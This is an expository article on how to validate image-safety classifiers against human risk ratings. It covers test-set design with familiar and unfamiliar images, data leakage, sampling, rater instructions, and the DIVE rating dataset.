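# Validating image-safety classifiers against human risk ratings on familiar and unfamiliar images

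## Image-safety classifiers and why they are checked against people

An image-safety classifier is a computer model that takes an image and outputs a safe/unsafe label, a category of harm such as violence or self-harm, or a number for how unsafe the image is. Online platforms run these classifiers on the pictures their users upload, and companies that offer image generators run them on the pictures their models produce. Researchers also use them to count how often a generator produces harmful images. Whether an image is unsafe depends on how people see it and on the rules they set, so researchers check a classifier by asking several people to rate the same images and measuring how closely its output follows their ratings.

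### How the classifiers work

Many small classifiers start from an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a long list of numbers (an embedding) so that pictures with similar content get similar lists. The usual encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on about 400 million images paired with text from the web. The developer leaves CLIP unchanged ("frozen") and trains only a small classification head, which maps the embedding to safe or unsafe. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested five widely used classifiers that predate large vision-language models, and four of them use CLIP. The classifiers differ in their training data, which for MultiHeaded was only AI-generated images and for NSFW_Detector was real-world images from the web.

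A dedicated filter looks for one kind of content or guards one product. NudeNet is the standard nudity detector. Its developers trained the whole network on labelled images of nudity rather than building on CLIP. It returns a list of exposed body parts with a confidence for each, and the user sets the confidence threshold. The filter that ships with the image generator Stable Diffusion is also dedicated, but it uses CLIP to compare each new picture with 20 sensitive concepts and blocks the picture if the match is too close.

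The newer design is a vision-language model, a language model that accepts images as well as text. The user supplies the image together with a written policy and asks whether the image violates it. Google's ShieldGemma Team, in *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), gets a number out of this by comparing how likely the model is to begin its answer with "Yes" and with "No". If L stands for the log likelihood of each word, then

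$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{L_{\text{Yes}}/T} + \alpha}{e^{L_{\text{Yes}}/T} + e^{L_{\text{No}}/T} + 2\alpha}$$

where T controls how sharply the score reacts to the gap between the two words and α pulls the score towards one half. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEVISION*, built a model that also takes its policy from the user and returns either a bare label or a label with an explanation.

With this design, an operator can change the policy by editing text, without retraining anything, but the classifier may still miss some kinds of image that the policy covers. The F1 score, a common measure of performance, combines recall (the share of truly unsafe images that the classifier flags) with precision (the share of flagged images that are truly unsafe) and reaches 1 when both are perfect. *SingGuard* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.83 for one such model, LlamaGuard3-Vision, on pornography and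 0.0025 on weapons. Performance also depends on how the prompt is worded. When Qu and colleagues gave GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model of this type, three differently worded prompts, its overall F1 ranged from 0.61 to 0.71.

### Filter and measuring instrument

A classifier used as a filter blocks the images it flags before the viewer sees them. Its operator can choose whether to err toward blocking too much or too little. A children's site may accept many needless blocks so that few unsafe images get through.

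The same classifier can also be used to measure how safe a generator is. Researchers proposing a way to make a generator safer typically produce thousands of images with and without their method, run a classifier over both sets, and publish the share it flags. Nobody looks at most of the images. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) set a pattern that is still in use. It generated ten images for every prompt in a test collection called I2P and counted an image as inappropriate if either NudeNet or a broader classifier called Q16 flagged it. It did not use Stable Diffusion's own filter for this measurement because that filter raised too many false alarms, though an operator might well accept them when filtering images.

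*SHIFT* (2026) applies the same either-or rule but changes which NudeNet detections count. In 2022 only exposed genitalia counted, whereas *SHIFT* counts nine body parts, including exposed feet, armpits and bellies. Published rates from the same pair of classifiers can therefore measure different things.

Even with the definition fixed, the classifier's errors affect the published rate. Suppose a share p of a generator's images is truly unsafe, the classifier has recall r, and it wrongly flags a share f of the safe images. The reported rate is then rp + f(1 − p). Qu and colleagues found that on hateful content Q16 missed 30.6% of the unsafe images and flagged 16.6% of the safe ones. With those error rates, a generator whose images are 10% hateful would get a reported rate of about 22%. If a new safety method halved the true share to 5%, the reported rate would fall only to about 19%. With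 GPT-4V's error rates on the same content, the reported rate for the original generator would be 47%. These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary output, since Qu and colleagues collected their images by searching for unsafe keywords, which brings in many borderline safe ones. But the same kind of error can occur with other classifiers and content, and when unsafe images are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber them.

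A classifier's errors do not necessarily cancel when it scores a generator before and after a change. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, found that NudeNet and Q16 often pass meaningless noise as safe, so a method that breaks the generator can get a good safety score. Kil and colleagues replaced the two-way label with four classes, including one for images that no longer show what the prompt asked for.

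### Why the check needs people

Researchers often check one classifier against another, which is cheaper than collecting human ratings. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) compared safety scores from GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, with scores from Q16 across a range of models and settings. The two correlated at 0.943, which the paper presents as support for using GPT-4o as a metric. This support seems weaker than the paper suggests, because two classifiers with the same blind spot will also agree, and comparing whole settings lets errors on single images average out.

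Sometimes a classifier is also part of the method being evaluated. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) uses NudeNet to steer its generator away from nudity, and notes that grading the results with NudeNet would be circular. It uses two other models as judges instead, which avoids the circularity but leaves open whether any of the three models matches human judgments. That agreement can vary widely between classifiers. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), three candidates matched human labels on 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the same images.

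A classifier's risk score is the number it gives for how unsafe an image is, before anyone applies a threshold. A human risk rating is one person's judgement of how unsafe the image is, given on an ordered scale. This is usually a Likert scale, which most often has five answers, here running from 1 (safe) to 5 (unsafe). Because people differ, researchers collect several ratings of each image and use their average, the panel mean, as the human reference. They then summarise how well the risk scores and panel means agree with a correlation, a number that is 1 when the two rise together perfectly and near 0 when they have no such relation.

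The choice of test images also matters. Familiar (in-distribution) images come from the same source as the classifier's training data and show the same kinds of content. Unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) images differ from the training data in source, style, content, kind of harm or the standard applied. In tests by Qu and colleagues, NSFW_Detector, which was trained on real-world images, reached an F1 of 0.783 on real-world sexual content and 0.678 on AI-generated sexual content. Images can also be unfamiliar because they combine things in a new way. In *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied images in which two individually harmless things take on a harmful meaning together. They built a classifier to count these images, which they describe as an auditing instrument and not a filter for general deployment. When they retrained two existing classifiers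 on some of these combinations, the classifiers did worse on combinations left out of the training.

### From graded ratings to two classes: the case of Q16

Q16, the classifier behind many of these published rates, was built from graded human ratings collected for moral psychology, but it discarded the grades. Crone, Bode and colleagues (2018) assembled 2,941 photographs for *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)*, excluding cartoons and other non-photographic images. They collected about 820,500 judgements from 2,716 people in the United States and at the University of Melbourne, and each photograph got about 35 ratings on each of eight questions. One question asked people to rate what the picture portrays from 1 ("immoral/blameworthy") to 5 ("moral/praiseworthy"). This scale measures morality, not danger, so a photograph of a natural disaster could be hard to look at without showing anything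 blameworthy.

Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, used these moral ratings to build a classifier called Q16. It is named after question 16 of a standard questionnaire for people who publish datasets, which asks whether the data might offend, insult, threaten or cause anxiety. Q16 keeps CLIP frozen and starts from two short text prompts, one for positive content and one for negative. Training adjusts only the embeddings of those two prompts, until the images of each class lie closer to their own prompt than to the other. Because so little needs to be learned, 60 training images were enough to bring accuracy above 90%.

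To get two classes, Schramowski and colleagues used cut-offs that Crone and colleagues had suggested. Images with a mean rating below 2.5 were classed as inappropriate (962 images), and those with a mean above 3.5 were counterexamples (712 images). That leaves 1,267 photographs in the middle, or 43% of the database. The full training set had 1,506 images, which is nine-tenths of the other 1,674, as ten-fold cross-validation requires, so the middle images appear not to have been used in training or testing. The best version of Q16 reached 96.3% accuracy. This is a good result on images that people, on average, placed clearly on one side, but it doesn't measure accuracy on the images in between, where a moderator would most want help.

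To document large datasets, Schramowski and colleagues lowered the cut-off from 2.5 to 1.5 and ran the classifier over ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million pictures. It flagged 40,501, with gas masks, guillotines and revolvers as the largest groups. They intended a person to review such a list, advised against removing images based on it, and named graded levels of inappropriateness as a next step. Later users mostly kept only the flag. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes Q16 as matching the image embedding against stored prompts and recording only whether the result is the safe one. The underlying similarities are graded, but that information is lost before the flagged images are counted.

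A safe/unsafe label tests only whether the classifier puts an image on the right side of one line. It cannot show whether the classifier ranks a nearly unacceptable image as riskier than a mildly unpleasant one, and operators rely on that ordering whenever they move a threshold. Graded ratings can test the ordering, but only within limits, because people are themselves unsure about small differences. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, sorted safety examples, including images with accompanying text, into five levels and asked annotators which of two examples was riskier. The annotators reproduced the intended order in 61.8% of pairs one level apart and in 80.2% of pairs further apart.

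### Perception and policy

A high correlation with human ratings supports the claim that a classifier tracks human perception, but it does not show that the classifier applies a written policy correctly. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this by keeping the image the same and changing the policy. A policy for medical education, for example, might allow a nude image that a family-safety policy blocks. Of the 265 images in the test, 262 are allowed under at least one policy and blocked under another, so a single mean rating from a human panel cannot agree with both verdicts. Models that could recognise risky content did not necessarily adjust to the change of policy. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a general-purpose model, had an average F1 of 61.0 out of 100 but scored 2.4 on a measure that gives credit only for handling the change of verdict. An image may also break a policy without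 looking unsafe to anyone, since some of the policies concern brands and intellectual property.

The wording of the question also affects people's answers. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) showed people pictures of clothing, meals and dogs. Some participants said which features were present, such as high sugar content. Others saw a rule against those features and said whether the picture broke it. People were less willing to say that a picture broke the rule than to report the features the rule prohibited. For meals and dogs, the average gap between the two groups was around 20 percentage points. A similar gap could affect the test by Song and colleagues, who derive their labels by applying fixed rules to reported features, although human judges working blind matched those labels 88% to 90% of the time. Asking raters "how unsafe is this image?"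 measures their perception of the image, so researchers who want to know whether it breaks a policy would need to show raters that policy.

### Six images

Suppose five people rate three photographs and three paintings, and a classifier trained only on photographs scores the same six images. All the numbers are invented.

| Image | Panel mean (1 safe, 5 unsafe) | Risk score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
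| A. Photograph of a kitchen | 1.2 | 0.05 |
| B. Photograph of a boxing match | 2.4 | 0.30 |
| C. Photograph of a badly injured person | 4.6 | 0.93 |
| D. Painting of a red sunset | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| E. Painting of a duel | 2.6 | 0.10 |
| F. Painting of a massacre | 4.4 | 0.55 |

If an image counts as unsafe when its panel mean is above 3, and the classifier flags scores above 0.5, the labels agree on all six images and a safe/unsafe test would show perfect accuracy. But six images make fifteen pairs, and such a test checks the order of only the eight that pair a safe image with an unsafe one. The classifier gets the order wrong in three of the other seven. One of these errors, B against E, means little, because the panel means differ by no more than they would if one rater changed a rating by one step. The error with the sunset is more serious, because an operator who lowered the threshold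 to 0.33 to protect children would block the sunset and let the duel through. An operator who raised the threshold to 0.6 would let the massacre through.

The scores rise with the ratings every time on the photographs, but not on the paintings. Three paintings are too few to tell whether the classifier is worse at judging paintings or only misjudged one odd sunset.

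## Choosing the test images, familiar and unfamiliar

Whether the test needs more paintings, or any at all, depends on what the researcher wants to claim. If the claim is that the classifier ranks images from one benchmark in the order people would, a random sample of that benchmark is enough, as long as it leaves out anything the classifier trained on. Paintings then matter only if the benchmark contains them. If the claim is that the classifier works on any image generator, the researcher can't sample from all of them, since some don't exist yet, and has to pick several that supplied no training images and argue that they resemble the rest. The number of generators then matters more than the number of images, because the researcher can't tell from ten thousand images from a single new generator whether that generator happened to be an easy one.

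Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *REALIS*, designed their dataset to support a claim of this kind, though they study the detection of AI-generated images, not image safety. The dataset covers 42 generators. A few appear in the training, validation and test sets, while others appear only in the test set, so each detector gets separate results for familiar and unfamiliar generators. They also compute the result for each generator before averaging, so that a generator with many images doesn't dominate the average.

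A claim about how a classifier will perform on a particular site requires another set of images, drawn from what people upload there and rated by that site's standard.

### How an image can be unfamiliar

A test image can differ from the training data in at least five ways, each of which tests a different part of the classifier.

| What is new | Mild example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Visual source or style | Training had photographs of boxing matches, and the test has an oil painting of one | Whether the image encoder gives similar embeddings to the same content in a different look |
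| Generator | A generator that supplied no training images draws a boxing match from a familiar kind of prompt | Whether the classification head relies on rendering quirks of the training generator |
| Combination of known objects | Training had swimmers and red warning flags, but never a swimmer walking past the flag | Whether the classifier can judge a relation between objects |
| Kind of harm | Training covered violence and nudity, and the test has a forged parking permit | Whether the training labels or written policy cover the harm, and whether the classifier can read text in a picture |
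| Policy or audience | A photograph of a glass of wine, judged first for a general site and then for a children's site | Whether the classifier can apply a new standard to content it already recognises |

To isolate the effect of style, Qu and colleagues altered photographs while trying to keep their content the same. They took 40 unsafe photographs that the classifiers had judged correctly, repainted each in the style of an oil painting at six strengths, and also rearranged each into grids of four, nine and sixteen smaller pictures. The three classifiers, all trained on photographs, generally made more mistakes as the style grew stronger and the grids finer. But repainting often changed the content too, and only 17 of the 40 photographs remained after a manual check. Qu and colleagues also left open whether a painted scene is as unsafe as a photographed one, so a panel should rate the painting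 itself. If the painting keeps the photograph's rating, a classifier may look wrong for responding to a difference that people also see.

Testing a classifier under a new policy doesn't require new images. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applied five policies to the same 62 pairs of images, and the share that counted as unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest. A classifier that takes no policy as input gives each image the same score under every policy, so the test only measures how far the classifier's learned standard is from the new one. Under the most permissive policy, the test can't measure even that, because correlation is undefined when every label is the same.

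Song and colleagues tested models on 16 policies of the kind used in training and on 12 held-out policies, and kept the training images out of both tests. This is a good check on new policies, but it does not isolate the effect of changing the policy. The tests use 130 and 152 images from a total of 265, so only 17 images appear in both, and a gap between the two results could come partly from differences in the images.

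A new audience changes the standard much as a new policy does, except that the new standard comes from the raters. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of cannabis, which is legal in some countries and illegal in others. To test the effect of a new audience, a researcher would show the same pictures to a second panel from that audience.

### Random and group-disjoint splits

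The familiar images also need care, because an image left out of the training data can still be nearly identical to one in it. Researchers usually create a familiar test set with a random split, shuffling all the images and setting some aside. In a group-disjoint split, they first group the images by a shared feature, such as prompt, concept, source or generator, and then set aside whole groups.

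An invented dataset contains twelve generated images. Images 1 to 3 show campfires, 4 to 6 boxing matches, 7 to 9 traffic accidents and 10 to 12 street protests. For each scene, the first two images come from one prompt and are nearly identical, and the third comes from a reworded prompt. The panel's mean risk ratings are about 1.4 for the campfires, 2.5 for the boxing, 3.8 for the accidents and 2.0 for the protests.

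Suppose a random split puts images 2, 5 and 9 in the test set. Images 2 and 5 have near-duplicates in training (images 1 and 4). Image 9 has a prompt of its own, but training images 7 and 8 show the same kind of accident. A classifier that only looks up the most similar training image and returns its rating would give the three test images about 1.4, 2.5 and 3.8. It would rank them perfectly without having learned anything general about what makes an image unsafe.

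The researcher then splits by prompt, drawing image 3 and the pair 4 and 5 for the test set. No prompt now appears in both the training and test sets. But the training set still has two campfires and a boxing match, so the lookup works as well as before.

Finally the researcher splits by scene and puts all three boxing images in the test. The lookup now has to borrow a rating from a campfire, an accident or a protest, and it will get the boxing right only by luck. (Three images of one scene hardly differ in their ratings, so a real test would hold out many scenes.)

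Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *E-Waste-Bench*, a collection of photographs of computer hardware, measure this problem with a leakage rate:

$$L = \frac{\text{test images with a group mate in training}}{\text{all test images}}$$

The rate depends on what counts as a group, as the invented dataset shows.

| Split | Test images | Leakage by prompt | Leakage by scene |
|---|---|---|---|
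| Random | 2, 5, 9 | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| By prompt | 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 3/3 |
| By scene | 4, 5, 6 | 0 | 0 |

Splitting the images by prompt is enough to test a claim that the classifier ranks new images of known scenes, since sharing scenes with the training data is part of what makes those images familiar. A claim that covers new scenes requires splitting by scene.

In real datasets the rates can be just as high. *E-Waste-Bench* would have a leakage rate of 0.75 under a random split if only near-duplicate photographs counted as group mates. *Scoring, Not Learning* (2026) found that shuffling the filenames of product photographs scraped from shops left 60.5% of the test images with a pixel-identical copy in training. Generated images add the problem of shared prompts. Gushchin and colleagues turned each real photograph into a prompt, gave it to three or four generators, and kept the photograph and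 all its generated versions on the same side of the split. *AIGI-26* (2026), another benchmark for detecting generated images, also keeps all images that share a prompt together.

Removing near-duplicates does not keep familiar combinations out of a randomly chosen test set. Zhang and colleagues discarded about 20,000 of their 100,000 candidate prompts for being too similar to others. They still had an average of about 115 prompts for each of their 51 harmful combinations, so a random split puts practically every combination in both the training and test sets. When they split by combination instead, one retrained classifier's recall was 68%, compared with 91% under the random split.

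Leakage can also change which model looks better. *Refnd* (2026) predicted the strength of antimicrobial peptides, which are short protein chains, and scored the predictions by Pearson correlation, a measure of how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Under a random split, a simple linear model reached 0.60 and a neural network 0.66. With the leakage removed, both fell to about 0.51, so the network no longer had an advantage.

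Leakage does not always inflate the result this much. Lobandi and colleagues put the near-duplicates of test images back into the training set, which raised the leakage rate from 0 to 0.37. Measured accuracy rose by 3.0 percentage points when a model had labelled the test images, but by less than 0.1 when people had. Their explanation is that models had also labelled the training images, so a classifier that memorised a duplicate would repeat the model's label, and any mistake in that label would be marked correct against model labels but wrong against human ones. A human panel may therefore give some protection, but probably not if the same people also rated the training images by the same standard, because the memorised ratings would then match the test ratings.

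To group images, researchers commonly look for near-duplicates with a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that changes little when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. But if they link A to B and B to C because each pair is similar, a group can grow until its members have little in common. An early version of *E-Waste-Bench* merged 76,558 product shots into one group this way, mostly because they all had white backgrounds. The hashes also don't detect shared prompts and concepts, so researchers need to record those from the start.

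Holding out both prompts and generators means discarding some images. Suppose three generators each produce images of the four scenes above, and the researcher holds out one scene and one generator. The classifier trains on the other three scenes from the other two generators. Testing it on those two generators' images of the held-out scene shows how well it handles a new scene. Comparing that result with its performance on the held-out generator's images of the same scene shows the added effect of a new generator. The researcher discards the held-out generator's images of the three training scenes, because training on them would expose the classifier to that generator, and testing on them would reuse scenes from training.

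### When an unseen dataset is not new

Image-safety datasets often have a common origin, so a dataset that another team built may not be unseen, although researchers often call it that. Helff and colleagues built the LlavaGuard dataset on the same moral-psychology photographs that were used to train Q16, and added pictures from web searches. Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025), in *SafetyPairs*, took their unsafe images from the LlavaGuard dataset, and Piao and colleagues took theirs from its test portion. Testing Q16 on any of these three datasets may therefore include some of its own training photographs, in some cases lightly edited.

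The problem also occurs outside safety. Lobandi and colleagues found that 49% of the distinct images in nine public collections had a near-duplicate in another of the nine. Nearly all of these images were in three collections that were versions or re-uploads of one another. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) notes that COCO, a standard image collection, includes its 2014 validation images in its 2017 training set.

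Two datasets can also come from the same generator even if they have no images in common. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that most of the AI-generated images they collected come from Stable Diffusion. If a classifier trained on those images did well on a different set of Stable Diffusion images, that would be weak evidence of how it would do on images from other generators, because the new scenes would have the same rendering quirks as the training images.

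A shared taxonomy, the list of harms a dataset covers, is easier to overlook. Qu and colleagues took their eleven categories from OpenAI's content policy for its image generator. Zhang and colleagues based theirs on the policies of OpenAI and three other companies, and on earlier benchmarks. The images differ a great deal, but the two teams looked for many of the same harms. A classifier that does well on both datasets could still fail on a harm that neither list contains. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested one such gap, using generated diagrams, forms and records that help someone do harm without showing anything disturbing. Five dedicated safety classifiers, given only the images, caught between 2% and 44% of them.

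A really unrelated dataset usually differs in style, generator, content and standard at once, so if agreement drops, the researcher cannot tell which difference caused it. Such a dataset is still worth testing on as a check on the whole system, but this can't replace tests that change one thing at a time.

### Natural, balanced and stratified samples

The researcher also has to decide how many mild and how many severe images to include. This choice can change the correlation a good deal even when the classifier's accuracy stays the same. Suppose a classifier's scores, converted to the five-point scale, differ from the panel mean by a random error with a standard deviation of 1 for mild and severe images alike. If 90% of the images have a panel mean of 1 and the rest are spread evenly over 2, 3, 4 and 5, the Pearson correlation is about 0.64. With equal numbers at all five levels, it is about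 0.82. If the researcher keeps only the 1s and 5s, in equal numbers, it rises to 0.89.

Sampling at natural frequency means drawing images at random from those the classifier will score in use. This lets an operator measure how well the scores follow people's judgements on the site's own traffic. Most of that traffic is usually safe, which tends to lower the correlation and leaves the result dependent on a handful of severe images. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* used a random sample of 400 generated images, which represents that study's collection but not necessarily the images ordinary users produce.

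A sample balanced by category has the same number of images for each kind of harm, however rare some kinds are. Helff and colleagues balanced their test set across both harm categories and four grades of severity. Balancing by category helps test whether the classifier works on every kind of harm. Its effect on the correlation with human ratings depends on how severe the categories are, and a correlation pooled across categories can mislead. If people rate most violent images around 4 and most spam around 2, a classifier that recognises only the category would get a respectable correlation while ranking the images within each category no better than chance. The researcher should therefore also report the correlation within each category.

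Stratified sampling divides the score range into bands and draws a set number of images from each. It tests whether the scores track human judgement from safe to unsafe, but it usually raises the correlation above what it would be on images sampled as they naturally occur. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?*, used ten bands of equal width for an automated system that scores test answers from 1 to 5. For some test questions, certain bands stayed empty because the system never gave scores in them. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), which checked an automated judge on a stratified sample, warns that the resulting agreement describes the sample, not the judge's average agreement in use.

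A researcher who knows how common each band is can get back to natural frequency by weighting. If band h holds a share W of all images, and the sampled images in it have an average rating ȳ, the average rating over all images is estimated by

$$\bar{y} = \sum_h W_h\,\bar{y}_h$$

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) uses this estimate to get more out of a limited number of human labels. Applying the same weights to the individual images also estimates the natural correlation.

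When the bands come from the classifier's own scores, a small sample from the lowest band can miss unsafe images that the classifier scored as very safe. These are the errors an operator would most want to know about. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 images fall in the lowest band, and 1% of those are unsafe. A sample of 30 images from that band would most likely contain none of the 90 unsafe ones. The researcher can draw many more images from the lowest band, or form the bands from a small round of human ratings instead.

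### A recommended design

A workable design has one familiar set and several unfamiliar sets, each of which changes one thing. For a classifier trained on realistic pictures from a single generator, the sets could be:

- a familiar set, with new prompts for known scenes, drawn by the training generator in the same realistic style
- the same prompts and generator, but with the pictures drawn as paintings
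- the same prompts in the original style, given to several generators that supplied no training images
- the training generator and style again, but with known objects in combinations that never occurred in training
- the training generator and style with a kind of harm that the training labels did not cover
- the familiar images themselves, rated under a different policy or by a different panel

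If the claim is about a particular site, the test sets should also include a natural sample of its traffic. The other sets should have a similar spread of ratings, since differences in spread alone will make the correlations differ.

All the sets need hard benign images, which are safe pictures that look unsafe, such as a stage fight or red paint spilled on a floor. Without them, a classifier can do well by reacting to anything red. Zhu and colleagues included 200 harmless controls with the same visual forms as their 500 harmful images, so a classifier that flagged every official-looking document would be easy to detect. Helbling and colleagues used an editing model to make unsafe images safe with a small change, and kept 1,510 pairs of original and edited images. Eight vision-language models were all less accurate on these pairs than on the LlavaGuard images, by 0.2 to 5 percentage points,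 and their most common error was to call both images in a pair safe.

Edited pairs take many attempts to produce because most edits fail. In *SafetyPairs*, 72% did not pass an automatic check, and people rejected 23% of those that did. Only the safe image of each pair has gone through the editing model, so a classifier could in principle tell the two apart by traces of the editing. Making an irrelevant edit to the unsafe image as well would remove that clue.

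Even with this design, changing the generator may also change what the pictures show. Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to ten generators and checked automatically how often both requested things appeared in the picture. Both appeared in 49% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older model, and in 99% of those from the newer FLUX.1. A classifier could seem to do worse on FLUX.1 only because more of its pictures contain the difficult combination. The researcher should check that each picture shows what the prompt asked for, and have the panel give every version a new rating.

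## Collecting human risk ratings and measuring their reliability

Risk ratings depend on what researchers ask and whom they ask. DIVE, a public dataset of safety ratings for AI-generated images, shows how much both matter. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) built the dataset by having 637 people from 30 demographic groups rate 1,000 images on a five-point scale.

### The rating task

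Rastogi and colleagues asked raters how harmful they found each image and how harmful other people would find it, on a scale from 0 ("Not at all harmful") to 4 ("Completely harmful"). Raters generally expected others to see more harm than they saw themselves. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) analysed the same ratings in *Just a strange pic* and found that men's own ratings averaged 0.77, while their estimates of other people's ratings averaged 1.13. For women, the averages were 0.98 and 1.21.

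The first question suits a test of whether risk scores follow people's own reactions. The second collects guesses about other people's reactions, which may be closer to what a platform worries about. Researchers can also show raters a written policy and ask whether the image breaks it. Balagopalan and colleagues found that this can change the answers too. Researchers who ask more than one of these questions should keep the answers separate. For much of their analysis, Rastogi and colleagues took the higher of each rater's two answers, so a score of 3 can mean that the image disturbed the rater or that the rater expected it to disturb someone else.

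Raters in DIVE also saw the prompt that had produced each image, and some of them judged the prompt. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the prompt's effect on the ratings from the image's. If a classifier receives only the image, the raters should see only the image too.

Raters also need to know what the points on the scale mean. Written anchors describe each point, preferably with an example. For a general audience, a researcher might write:

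- 1: nothing that viewers would object to, such as a kitchen
- 2: rough or slightly unpleasant, such as a boxing match
- 3: upsetting to some viewers, such as a street fight with minor injuries
- 4: upsetting to most viewers, such as a person with a serious wound
- 5: too disturbing to show without a warning, such as a graphic death

Anchors like these make ratings easier to compare, but they also set the boundaries between risk levels, so rating becomes more like applying a policy.

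For *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) employed 225 annotators with more than two years' experience of similar work to rate images paired with a user's text. The researchers gave them written definitions of "safe", "borderline" and "unsafe", with further instructions for each of 15 kinds of harm. The annotators first practised on 170 examples, and the researchers revised the instructions where people had interpreted them differently. Agreement reached 0.806 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. The corresponding figure for DIVE is 0.24.

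Better instructions can't explain the whole difference, because the VLSU annotators were also professionals choosing among only three grades, and many of their examples were plainly safe. Even so, two annotators gave the same grade only 61% of the time when the image, the text and the combination were all borderline, compared with 94% when all three were safe. One of the researchers graded the images without the text, so the alpha doesn't cover those grades.

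Some raters will not know how to rate an image. If they have to choose a number, many will probably pick the middle one, so a 3 could mean either moderate risk or that the rater didn't know. Rastogi and colleagues offered "Unsure" as an answer and asked the people who chose it whether they couldn't make sense of the picture, lacked the cultural context, or had another reason. The researcher should leave "Unsure" answers out of the panel mean and report how common they are on each set of images, since unfamiliar images may well get more of them.

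Practice images let people learn the scale and decide whether they want to continue. The DIVE tutorial explained each kind of harm, showed typical image defects and gave raters an idea of the content to come. The real task included five plainly harmless images among about 50 others to check attention. Someone who clicks "Not at all harmful" every time would pass this check, so Rastogi and colleagues also flagged people who chose that answer more than 35 times. But a tolerant person could do that honestly, and automatically excluding everyone flagged would raise the panel's mean ratings. The researchers therefore reviewed each flagged person's answers before deciding whether to exclude them.

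Each rater should see the images in a different random order, because a mild picture may seem milder after a shocking one. Familiar and unfamiliar images should be mixed in the same session. If one panel rates the photographs in March and another rates the paintings in June, a difference in agreement could come from the panels rather than the pictures.

Raters shouldn't see the classifier's scores or know which images come from the familiar set. A person who sees a risk score of 0.93 beside a picture is likely to rate the picture higher than they otherwise would. The correlation between ratings and scores would then partly measure the classifier's influence on the raters. Showing the images in order of their scores would cause a milder form of the same problem.

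Rating unsafe images can be distressing. Rastogi and colleagues recruited only people who had opted in to studies with harmful content. They kept each image hidden until the rater chose to see it, and let people skip images or leave at any point. Palaskar and colleagues limited how long annotators could spend on sensitive material each day, blurred images where possible, and gave annotators 24-hour access to health support. Annotators could opt out without affecting their employment.

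These protections can also affect the results. The people who skip an image are probably those who would have rated it riskiest, so its panel mean may be too low. People who opt in may also be harder to shock than the general public. The researcher should record how many people skipped each image, but neither problem is a reason to remove the protections.

### What the DIVE ratings show

The images came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge in which people submitted innocent-looking prompts that led image generators to produce unsafe pictures. Five raters trained in safety policy had already labelled each picture safe, unsafe or unsure. The person who submitted the picture was counted as voting unsafe, making six votes in total. Rastogi and colleagues chose pictures that had divided these voters, starting with those with three unsafe votes. Pictures with six unsafe votes made up 44%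 of the original collection but only 5.5% of DIVE. The final set has 450 images involving bias or stereotypes, 300 with sexually explicit content and 250 with violence.

The 30 groups cover every combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities, and all the raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. Each person rated about 50 images. The paper reports 20 to 30 raters per image, although its total of 31,980 responses implies an average of about 32.

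Inter-rater reliability was only 0.24, partly because of how Rastogi and colleagues chose the images. Raters would agree more on a set that ranged from harmless images, such as kitchens, to very violent ones, such as massacres, so this figure doesn't measure how much people disagree about ordinary images.

Demographic groups differed, but mostly by small amounts. When judging harm to themselves, a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater with a probability of 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.55 for women compared with men, and 0.503 for the youngest age band compared with the oldest. On the question about harm to others, all three probabilities were closer to 0.5.

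People within a group disagreed with each other almost as much as people across the whole panel did. Even the most cohesive group defined by both age and ethnicity, Black raters aged 18 to 27, had a reliability of only 0.33. Recruiting raters from only one group would therefore do little to reduce the noise, and the ratings would represent only that group.

Small differences between groups can still change an image's label when the panel is small. Rastogi and colleagues simulated this by drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, 100 times for each image. They counted an image if, in at least half of the draws, the group's average rating was unsafe and the other average was safe. The counts for South Asian, Latinx and Black raters were each between 24 and 28 of the 450 bias images, or about 5% to 6%.

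Such differences don't seem to arise mainly because people are more sensitive to images of their own group. Wang and colleagues tested this explanation using the gap between each person's two answers, which is smaller for women than for men. After they removed 350 sexual and gender-related images, the difference between men and women was almost the same. They got a similar result for White and non-White raters after removing images related to race and nationality.

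The panel also disagreed with the policy-trained raters. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same ratings, reports that 25% of the images were rated safe by most policy raters but unsafe by the panel. The two groups disagreed most about bias. For violence, the panel sometimes rated images safe that the policy raters had rated unsafe.

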